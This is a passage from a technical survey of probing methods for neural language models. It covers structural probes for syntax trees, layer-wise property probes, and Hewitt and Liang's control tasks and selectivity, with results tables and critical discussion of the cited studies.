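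Each layer had its own probe, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The probe's score was *R*², the share of the variation in the human data that it predicted for new words. *R*² is negative if the probe does worse than always guessing the average. To locate a property, the researchers averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how far its score exceeded the worst layer's. Unlike Tenney, Das and Pavlick's expected layer, this average depends on where a property is readable rather than where it first appears.

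Word frequency was most accessible in earlier layers, and concreteness and pleasantness in later ones. This order was broadly similar across models, with a rank correlation above 0.30 for every pair and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. It runs from usage to meaning and doesn't cover syntax. Many layers reached 80% to 90% of the best score, so the properties overlapped a good deal across layers, which the averages don't show.

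How the researchers obtained a word's vector mattered about as much as which model they used. They tried the word alone, the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and the word's average vector over 50 natural sentences. The word alone gave lower scores, which peaked in later layers.

They also report that the final layer was not the best for any property in any model. This result is based on selectivity, which is a probe's *R*² minus the *R*² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. The shuffled probe scored between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting its score always raised the result, most where the shuffled probe overfit badly. For example, a layer with an *R*² of 0.4 and a shuffled-probe score of −0.3 would have a selectivity of 0.7.

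In decoders, the last fifth of the layers contained fewer than 1% of the best layers, whether judged by selectivity or by plain *R*². In encoders, it contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by plain *R*². The advice to avoid the last layers is therefore much better supported for decoders.

Layer profiles describe a finished model, but researchers can also probe copies saved during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed 19 copies each of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained linear probes for 12 properties, including part of speech, named entities and word frequency. Decodability mostly rose throughout training, and they compared when it rose fastest with a measure of what the model was learning at the time.

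That measure, Concept Energy, starts from the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to a layer's activations, the direction in which a small change would affect the error most. A linear probe's weights also define a set of directions, which it uses to tell the classes apart. Wang and colleagues computed the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the probe's directions, then took the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the share expected for random directions. If the probe uses 16 directions out of 2,048, the expected share is 1/128 on average. A measured share of 1/16 would be eight times as large, giving a score of log₂ 8 = 3. To remove the effect of word identity, they then subtracted the score for a probe trained with a random label for each word.

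For parts of speech and most of the other classification tasks, Concept Energy peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training. Its first clear peak came at or before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The researchers infer that the prediction error becomes sensitive to a property's directions before a probe's score improves fastest.

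The comparison somewhat favors this result, because several of the curves have more than one peak and the researchers always used the earliest. But they also found the same order when they measured the later event without probe scores. For subject–verb agreement, the peak in Concept Energy came before the largest improvement in the model's own preference for grammatical sentences.

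## The structural probe: reading parse trees from distances

In edge probing, the probe receives two related words and only has to name the relation, so the results don't show whether a model's representations contain whole parse trees. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these trees in the distances between word vectors.

### Trees as distances

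They worked with dependency trees, in which every word except the root, usually the main verb, attaches to another word, called its head. A sentence of *n* words therefore has *n* − 1 links, or edges, and the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. The paper's accompanying blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". *Store* is next to *was* in the sentence but four edges away in the tree, through *to*, *went* and *chef*. *Chef* comes six words before *was* but attaches to it directly, because the chef was out of food.

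The distances determine the tree, because two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1. If a model placed its word vectors at these distances from each other, it would therefore encode the tree. Representations also have to hold a lot of other information, so Hewitt and Manning trained a matrix *B* to pick out the relevant directions. Their probe predicts the distance between words *i* and *j* as ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖², and training minimizes

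Σ*ₛ* (1/|*s*|²) × Σ*ᵢ,ⱼ* | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*)‖² |

where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance in the correct tree and |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*. Dividing by |*s*|² stops long sentences, which have more pairs of words, from dominating. The same *B* has to work for every sentence. Strictly speaking, this is not a linear probe, because the squared length is a quadratic function of the activations.

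To turn the predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to start from any word and repeatedly add the closest word still outside the tree. The links have no direction, so a second probe, with its own matrix, predicts each word's depth (its distance from the root) as ‖*Bhᵢ*‖². The deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

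### Why the distances are squared

Suppose three words form a chain, with the second attached to the first and the third to the second. Suppose also that multiplying their vectors by *B* gives 0, *e*₁ and *e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The squared distances are then 1 for each linked pair and 2 for the first and third words, the same as the distances in the tree. The plain distances would be 1, 1 and 1.41, so a probe trained to match those to the tree would have an error of 0.59 for the first and third words.

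Plain distances would work for this chain if the three points lay on a straight line, but they fail once a word has three neighbors. Any two neighbors are two edges apart and each is one edge from the word, so the word would have to lie halfway between them. The second and third neighbors would then both lie directly opposite the first, at the same point, although they should be two apart. Squared distances work if the word is at 0 and its neighbors are at the orthogonal unit vectors *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃, because each neighbor is then at squared distance 1 from the word and 2 from the other neighbors.

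*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Reif, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) proves that any tree with *n* words fits into *n* − 1 dimensions in this way. Each edge gets a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, and each word's vector is the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root. The difference between two words' vectors then has one unit-length component for each edge on the path between them, so by the Pythagorean theorem its squared length is the number of edges on that path.

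Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice and left the reason to future work. The square matters only for training, because taking the square root of every predicted distance doesn't change the order of the distances, so the spanning tree stays the same.

### Results on ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning used hand-parsed newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. Their main score was the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of links in the true parse tree that also appear in the predicted tree. They also calculated the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and how often the depth probe correctly identified the root.

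| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's input layer, without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's input layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
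| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

Adding an untrained LSTM to ELMo's input layer raised the score by 33 points, and training added another 17, so about two thirds of the improvement did not require training. Most of the untrained network's gain probably reflects word position, since linking each word to the next scores 48.9, and Hewitt and Manning found that the untrained network's trees were mostly small variations on such a chain. They did not test an untrained BERT, so the table does not show how much BERT's training contributed.

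The claim in the paper's abstract that the models embed "entire syntax trees" is too strong for a UUAS of 82.5. At that score, a typical 24-word sentence has about four wrong links, so few trees of that length can have been entirely correct.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in *B*, which sets the number of dimensions available for the tree. Accuracy stopped rising at 64 or 128 dimensions, so the syntax that the probe finds takes up a small part of the full space, which has 768 dimensions in BERT-base and 1,024 in the other two models. Sixty-four dimensions can exactly represent any tree with up to 65 words, by the theorem of Reif and colleagues, and few of the test sentences had more than 50.

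### A probe limited by its hypothesis

On a 1,024-dimensional layer, a structural probe with an unrestricted *B* has over a million weights, about as many as Hewitt and Liang's default MLP probe. Its limits come from the form of its predictions. It assigns each word a single point, and those points determine the distances between all pairs of words. A general classifier that scores pairs of words could instead learn separate rules for different combinations.

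ELMo's input layer gives every occurrence of *the* the same vector, so the predicted distance between two occurrences is zero for any *B*. The spanning tree then links them, although they aren't linked in the correct parse tree. Training *B* can't correct this error, which helps to explain why the input layer scored well below the simple chain.

Hewitt and Manning admit that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same representations, but they wanted to test the stricter claim that one fixed transformation reveals the distance between every pair of words. A high score is good evidence for this claim, but a low score would not show that a model lacks syntax. Restricting the probe to one transformation also doesn't rule out memorization, and control tasks for dependency links came later that year.

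### Probe or parser?

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether a probe needs its own training method. They compared the structural probe with a structured perceptron, an established type of parser, on the last layer of multilingual BERT. Both learned a matrix *B* of the same form, but the parser minimized

(total length of the correct tree) − (total length of the minimum spanning tree)

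with both lengths measured by the current predicted distances. This difference is zero when no other tree is shorter than the correct one. For the three-word chain, predicted distances of 1, 1 and 1.1 would be enough, whereas the structural probe would still have to move the last one to 2.

The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues converted both sets of predictions into trees and calculated the correlation from distances along those trees, the parser led by an average of only 0.0006. They tentatively recommend UUAS and conclude that the parser is the better tool.

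One of the paper's reviewers objected that the parser has the tree constraint built into its training, so it cannot show whether a probe would discover trees "organically". Hall Maudslay and colleagues fairly replied that the structural probe learns from the same labeled trees, converted into distances. But the parser only needs to distinguish near words from far ones, so its success supports the claim that a distance can identify which words share an edge, not Hewitt and Manning's stronger claim about distances.

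It is also unclear how much of the parser's 11-point lead came from BERT, because the comparison had no baseline using vectors without context. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) argues that a good probe should score high on contextual vectors and low on vectors without context. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell included such baselines in their next experiment.

### Parsing nonsense

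Word meaning can reveal a lot about a parse tree. A probe may place *eat* near *bread* because the two words often occur together, without any information about the sentence's grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained both methods on normal English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, in which pseudowords replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Each pseudoword matched the grammatical form of the word it replaced, so a plural noun became a plural pseudoword, and the original trees served as the correct answers.

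All the scores fell for the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With the perceptron, UUAS dropped by 15.4 points on average, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above the best comparison vectors, which combined fastText with word positions. The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared its distance correlation with a baseline that ignores the words and picks the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a baseline that links each word to the next.

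Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the drop may be due to the probes, which were trained on normal sentences and could use their meaning. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but there were too few pseudowords to do this.

Some of the drop may also come from the test itself. In "she ate the pizza with a fork", *with* belongs to *ate*, but in "she ate the pizza with anchovies" it belongs to *pizza*. If nonsense words replace *fork* and *anchovies*, even a person can't tell which tree is correct. BERT also receives unfamiliar words as fragments, which may disturb its representations for reasons unrelated to grammar. The experiment still shows that a score on ordinary text partly measures knowledge of which words go together.

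*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from a similar idea. It describes applying a structural probe to garbled text after training it on natural sentences with the language model Llama-3-8B. The resulting tree resembled that of a normal sentence with a similar meaning. This is weak evidence, because any set of distances has a minimum spanning tree and a single plausible example could be a coincidence.

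### Other geometries and annotations

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the probe's ordinary space with a curved one, where the available room grows rapidly away from the center, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. Chen and colleagues obtained better trees from BERT and suggested that probes using ordinary distances underestimate how much syntax it encodes, because those distances cannot model trees. That explanation doesn't hold for squared distances, which can represent any tree exactly given enough dimensions. The curved space may still suit BERT's vectors better or make the probe easier to train.

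The polar probe, introduced in 2024, uses the direction between word vectors as well as the distance. It is trained so that the differences *B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*) point the same way for links of the same type, such as verb to object, and at right angles for links of different types. The probe can then recover the type and direction of each link as well as its position. This makes the task much harder to solve by chance. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell calculate that a five-word sentence has 125 possible trees without labels or directions, but over a billion with both.

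The probe's score also depends on the annotation scheme. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reviews a comparison between Universal Dependencies, which emphasizes links between content words, and a variant closer to surface structure. In most languages, the structural probe did better with Universal Dependencies on both BERT and ELMo. The review also describes a result for multilingual BERT, in which a single matrix could reconstruct tree distances in all the languages tested. This suggests that the model encodes the syntax of different languages in a shared set of directions.

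### Does it hold in decoder models?

The method also finds trees in decoder models, but it doesn't seem to work better on larger ones. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance and similarity-aware entropy*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on five models with the Penn Treebank and a 64-dimensional probe. GPT-2's best UUAS was 77.6 on the development data. BERT-base did best, about three points ahead of the far larger GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They trained only one probe at each point in each model, so small differences may not be reliable.

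Decoders may be at a disadvantage because they process text from left to right. A decoder computes the vector for *chef* before it processes *was*, so all the information about their link has to go into the vector for *was*, whereas BERT can adjust both vectors.

Vigneaux and colleagues also calculated UUAS separately for each grammatical relation. Fixed expressions and auxiliary verbs scored high, while links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", scored low. On BERT-base, three features explained about 74% of the variation in UUAS between relations: how far apart the two words usually are, how much this distance varies, and how diverse the head words are. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diverse heads as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. The effect could also come from the probe, which uses the same matrix for every relation.

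In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested structural and polar probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes found syntactic links between words far more accurately than the raw activations or a baseline based on word positions. But their accuracy fell as linked words got farther apart and as sentences became more deeply nested. In simple sentences, a few adverbs between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

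The blog post from 2019 had shown four sentences in which the subject and verb stayed close in BERT's representations despite several nouns between them. But Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 controlled sentences and found that in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes often linked *are* to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*. These errors were more common when both nouns agreed with the verb, and somewhat less common with BERT-large. The researchers could not tell whether the errors came from the models, the probe's linear transformation or the probe's training data, in which most links join neighboring words.

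Researchers still use the original design. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) describes training 64-dimensional probes on every layer of language models and using the probes' predicted distances to compare word pairs in different grammatical constructions. The decoders in the studies by Vigneaux and Diego-Simón and their colleagues have at most about 7 billion parameters and are several years old, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models. Vigneaux and colleagues write that nobody has yet proved that a model uses the syntax that structural probes detect.

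## Part-of-speech tags and random labels: control tasks

Conneau and colleagues had found that untrained LSTMs did nearly as well as trained ones on several properties of sentences. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found the same for part-of-speech tags. They trained LSTMs on four tasks: translating, predicting the next word, copying a sentence and predicting the sentences around it. They then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to predict the 45 Penn Treebank tags from these networks and from an LSTM with random weights.

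With all the labeled data, the probe reached 93.8% accuracy on the untrained network and 97.0% on the best of the trained networks, a bidirectional language model. The gap widened when Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data.

| Probe's training data | Most common tag of each word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
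| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, the probe on the untrained network did worse than assigning each word its most common tag. It also fell below this baseline on a finer set of 1,327 tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbors. The trained network's lead on these finer tags grew from 8 points to 22.

Random weights can give a good score because they preserve the identity of words. Leaving out the gates that control an LSTM's memory, the state after word *t* is roughly

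*h_t* = tanh(*Wx_t* + *Uh_{t−1}*)

where *x_t* is the word's vector and *h_{t−1}* is the previous state. If *W* is a square matrix of random numbers, it is almost certainly invertible, so *Wx_t* still identifies the word. The term *Uh_{t−1}* adds a trace of the words before it. Given enough examples, a probe can learn which tag goes with *walks* after *the* and which with *walks* after *cat*, although the network has learned nothing.

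Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single state. Probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any of the trained ones. In tagging, a probe on the untrained word vectors alone scored 90% with all the data and 79% with 1% of it. Adding the random LSTM layer on top raised the score by almost four points with all the data but lowered it by about five with 1%. This also fits the explanation, because combinations of words recur less often than single words, so a probe needs more examples to memorize them.

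The trained networks were better at tagging and worse at identifying neighbors, so simple memorization is unlikely to explain their lead. But the amount of data given to the probe can change the conclusion. The best autoencoder's first layer scored below the untrained network's when the probe had all the data (93.1% against 93.8%), but well above it when the probe had 1% (82.3% against 74.5%). Later methods based on description length used a probe's need for data as a measurement.

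### A control task for five words

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure memorization more directly. Suppose a language has five words and four tags, and the researcher assigns each word type a random tag.

| Word type | Real tag | Random tag |
|---|---|---|
| *the* | determiner | verb |
| *cat* | noun | adjective |
| *likes* | verb | noun |
| *long* | adjective | verb |
| *walks* | verb or noun | determiner |

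Every token then receives the random tag of its type. In "the cat walks", the real tags are determiner, noun and verb, and the random ones are verb, adjective and determiner. In "the cat likes long walks", *walks* is a noun, but its random tag is still determiner. Grammar and context don't help predict the random tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.

Even perfect memory has a limit, because some test words never occur in training. If *s* is the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training and *c* is the accuracy of guessing, then

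ceiling = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*.

A probe trained on "the cat walks" has seen three of the five words in "the cat likes long walks". If it guesses the other two with 25% accuracy, its maximum accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Hewitt and Liang drew their random tags in the same proportions as the real ones, so that neither task had an easier mix of labels.

In the example, a probe that got every real tag right and perfectly memorized the control labels of the training words would still have a selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy) of 30 points, only because of the two unseen words. Selectivity therefore depends on the test set's vocabulary as well as on the probe.

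Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for dependency links, in which the probe must pick out each word's head. They randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. They use rules because sentences vary in length, so a fixed random position would not work. If *cat* gets the last-word rule, it attaches to *walks* in both of the sentences above. The resulting links don't form a tree, but Hewitt and Liang score each link separately in both the control task and the real one.

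### Results on ELMo

On the first LSTM layer of ELMo, a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer predicted real tags almost equally well, but their accuracy on random tags differed greatly.

| Probe for tags | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
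| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP's 92.8% was probably close to the ceiling, since no probe scored higher than 94.1% on the random tags. The linear probe also memorized a lot, as one would expect from Cover's count.

Dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero during training, was the usual way to keep probes simple. It did not make the MLP more selective. Dropout is meant to stop a model from learning details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, but a memorized pair of word and tag does hold elsewhere, because the control task gives the word the same tag in every sentence. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units worked much better. The probe then has to pass everything through ten numbers, which is apparently enough for the regularities of real tags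 but not for an arbitrary tag for every word. (One sentence of the paper puts the size of this hidden layer at 45, but the results table and the rest of the text put it at ten.)

Hewitt and Liang also tried other restrictions. A penalty on large weights raised selectivity at the right setting, but that setting was hard to guess in advance. Training on fewer sentences helped with tags but hurt accuracy on real dependency links. Stopping training early made little difference to the tagging probes.

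The simplest probe for dependency links was bilinear. It scored each possible head *j* of word *i* by *hⱼ*ᵀ*Ahᵢ*, where *A* is a learned matrix, and picked the head with the highest score.

| Probe for heads | Real heads | Random heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear, with weight penalty | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
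| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| The same, with weight penalty | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| The same, with 50 hidden units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The paper's text gives selectivities of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe and 1.3 for the default MLP with two hidden layers, but its table lists those figures for the versions with dropout. In the table, the default bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.6, and its advantage over the default MLP is about 5 points rather than 15. The table also contradicts the claim that carefully chosen settings always beat dropout, because the bilinear probe's selectivity was highest by far with dropout.

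The negative value for the MLP with one hidden layer means that finding real heads was harder than memorizing random ones. Selectivity therefore also depends on how hard the real task is, so comparing the 26.0 for tags with the 6.6 for heads makes little sense.

Hewitt and Liang found that the most accurate dependency probes were MLPs even after tuning for selectivity, so they did not reject MLP probes. They inferred that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. The evidence for this inference is modest. After both were tuned, the MLP with one hidden layer was slightly less accurate than the bilinear probe, at 90.5% against 91.0%. Only the MLP with two hidden layers remained more accurate, by less than two points, and it was less selective.

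They also compared the mistakes of ten linear and ten MLP probes with default settings. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns when the word came before another noun, as in "rental equipment", where the treebank labels *rental* an adjective. The linear probes were better with names such as *Environmental Systems Co.* The MLPs often labeled *Systems* a plural proper noun because of its final *s*, although the treebank labels it singular.

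Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detects that the word is plural and that it is a name, then combines the two features, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLP makes a distinction that the network does not. But "plural and a name" is linearly separable, unlike XOR, so a linear probe can also compute it from those two features. The errors show that the two kinds of probe behave differently, but the reason is still unknown.

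### Which layer is better at parts of speech?

Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Control tasks make this less clear. The table gives results for linear probes on both layers and on an untrained LSTM that receives ELMo's input vectors.

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
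| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes of the second layer score 0.6 points lower than probes of the first on real tags, but 6 points lower on random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech, and that this clue is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input. If so, the second layer might represent parts of speech as well as the first, or better.

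On real tags, the probe on ELMo's second layer scores only 0.3 points higher than the probe on an untrained LSTM with random weights. This gap understates what training added, because the second-layer probe had much less help from word identity and so must have relied more on information the layer learned in training. The untrained baseline is also unusually strong, because ELMo's input vectors were themselves trained and capture word endings.

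A layer can have higher selectivity than another without representing parts of speech any better, because selectivity also rises when a layer makes words harder to recognize. Layers can also differ in tagging accuracy before any training. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs, the first layer scored 93.8% and the second 90.3%. So when Belinkov and colleagues found the best tagging scores in the first layer of translation systems, some of that advantage may have come from the network's design rather than from what it had learned.

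### Does low selectivity make a score uninformative?

The argument for discounting a probe with low selectivity starts from the fact that it did well on random tags. Those tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the network cannot have supplied them, and the probe must have learned them by itself. A probe that can memorize random tags can memorize real ones too. By this reasoning, its score on the real tags reflects its training labels and shows little about the network.

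The probe learns random tags only partly by itself, because it can apply the tags from its training data only if the representation lets it recognize each word. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, encountered this dependence when two ways of testing a probe gave opposite results. In their method, the language model GPT-2 acts as its own probe. They give it a sentence followed by one word from that sentence, and train a "prefix", a series of artificial input vectors, to make the model output the word's tag.

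| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the untrained model, prompting did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns very little by itself. But on the trained model, it had the lowest selectivity of the three methods. Li and colleagues resolved the contradiction by also running the control task on the untrained model. All three methods did much worse there than on the trained model, so the control score doesn't depend only on the probe.

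This shows that selectivity depends on more than the probe, but not that GPT-2 contains the random tags. Prompting can still memorize tags, since it got three quarters of the random ones right on the trained model. The prefix seems to memorize well when it can use a trained network to recognize words. Hewitt and Liang had already found that control scores vary between layers, so the result corrects a common reading of their method more than the method itself.

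The inference from what a probe *can* memorize to what it *did* memorize is weaker. Cutting the MLP on ELMo's first layer from 1,000 hidden units to ten raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 but lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Most of the larger probe's capacity to memorize evidently made no difference to its score. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's test, which removed the memorizable items, also suggests that a probe can have the capacity to memorize without using it.

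Memorizing one tag per word also gives limited accuracy on the real task, because many words have more than one tag. Zhang and Bowman's list of each word's most common tag scored 89.9% on the same treebank. A probe that scores 97.3% must be using something else, presumably information about context, to gain the other seven points or so.

A score with low selectivity thus needs closer examination, but it may still be meaningful. Selectivity is most useful for choosing between probes with similar accuracy on the real task. There seems to be little reason to prefer an MLP that gains 0.1 points of accuracy but memorizes nearly every word. The choice is harder if the more selective probe is clearly less accurate, since the less selective one may have found information encoded nonlinearly.

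### Learning from neighboring words

A control task gives a word the same tag in every context, so it cannot detect when a probe learns grammar from combinations of words. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argued that this is a serious gap. If a word's vector also identifies the neighboring words, the probe can learn from its labels what those neighbors imply. Researchers often assume instead that a probe given one word's vector cannot work out relations between words, so any such relations must already be in the vector.

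They trained probes with 64 hidden units to identify the words around a given word from a vocabulary of 8,282. The highest accuracy across all layers was as follows.

| Word to name | BERT-base | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3 | 43.7 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | 12.8 |

Probes on BERT's input layer, which has no context, reached between 6% and 12% accuracy on the same tasks. Accuracy for the next word peaked at layer 3, where other researchers had found an attention head that attends specifically to the next word. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that BERT's better results in syntactic probing might come from a more exact record of nearby words rather than a better model of syntax.

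They propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identities of neighboring words. Anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should first be able to reject this hypothesis, but in their view none of the usual baselines can do so. Random tags and word vectors without context carry no information about neighboring words. An untrained network does pass on the neighbors' identities, but a trained one might simply pass them on in a more usable form. Restricting the probe doesn't rule out the hypothesis either, because nobody has proved that a given probe, with a given amount of data, is too weak to learn the task.

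Zhang and Bowman's experiments count against the simplest version of this hypothesis. Neighboring words were easiest to identify from their untrained LSTMs, but probes on those networks tagged less accurately than probes on the language models. With about 400 labeled sentences, a probe on the best trained network still reached 94.8% accuracy, although most pairs of neighboring words cannot have appeared in so little text. The probe has to treat an unfamiliar pair like a familiar one, which it can do only if the network gives similar words similar vectors.

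The disagreement is then partly about words. If a network encodes each word's neighbors in a way that gives nouns similar representations, and likewise verbs, one can call the result either a compressed record of the context or a representation of parts of speech. Kunz and Kuhlmann prefer to say that representations contain features that are more or less helpful for a task, and they doubt that extracting a structure is clearly distinct from learning it.

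### Control tasks for other kinds of data

Giving each sentence its own random label tests memorization no better than shuffling the labels does. Unlike words, whole sentences seldom appear in both the training and test data, so the probe can rarely reuse a label it has memorized.

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) used a control task with this problem in *Cosine Misleads*. They trained linear probes on five vision-language models to predict the correct answer, A, B, C or D, to multiple-choice questions about pictures. For the control, they gave each of the 191 questions a random letter, then trained the probes on some questions and tested them on others. They report selectivities above 25 points in all five models and conclude that the probes' capacity does not explain the probes' scores.

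Each probe had 2,048 inputs and only about 153 training questions, so by Cover's count it could probably memorize any labels. The control could not detect this capacity because no question appeared in both the training and test sets. For the weakest model, the real score was 48.7%, so a selectivity above 25 implies a control score below 23.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Selectivity was therefore roughly the real score minus chance. A better baseline is to always answer A, which would be right for 71 of the 191 questions, or 37%. The weakest model's probe beats that by less than 12 points.

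Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, probed seven models on six languages and used control tasks only where they fit. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for every word in the dataset, as Hewitt and Liang had done. For classifying news articles by topic, they instead compared the models with an untrained LSTM. For named entities, they compared the models with untrained copies of the same models, because names often consist of several words and it isn't obvious which unit should get the random label.

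At the best layer of each model, selectivity ranged from 31 to 43 points for isiXhosa but only from −1 to 8 for Igbo. Aduah and Meyer attribute Igbo's low values to the scarcity of its language family in the models' training data. That may be part of the reason, but training data cannot explain isiXhosa's high selectivity. AfriBERTa, which was trained without any isiXhosa, had a selectivity of 30.9 on isiXhosa and only 14.8 on Hausa, which it was trained on.

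The ceiling of the control task is a likely cause. IsiXhosa combines many grammatical elements in a single word, so a larger share of the words in a test set will be absent from the training set. This lowers the score on random tags and raises selectivity, as in the five-word example. Comparisons between models on one language avoid this problem, so their results are easier to trust. For isiXhosa, the two highest selectivity scores came from large models that had extra training on African languages, including isiXhosa.

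For other data, a control task may be able to use a recurring feature in place of the word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used position in a text. They studied two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before answering. They inserted the model's activations at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the activations by whether the second run gave the right answer, and trained linear probes to predict this label.

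Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well merely by detecting how far along a token is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this:

- In the origin control, every position in the reasoning has one random label for all questions. The 40th token might always count as a success and the 41st as a failure. This corresponds to Hewitt and Liang's random tag for each word type.
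- In the within-position control, the researchers shuffle the real labels among activations at the same position. If 30% of the activations at the 40th token succeeded, 30% still do, but which ones is random.

They tested every probe on questions it had not been trained on. The same positions recur across questions, so a probe can apply what it has memorized about them to new questions. The table gives the average AUC over 25 reasoning tasks.

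| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

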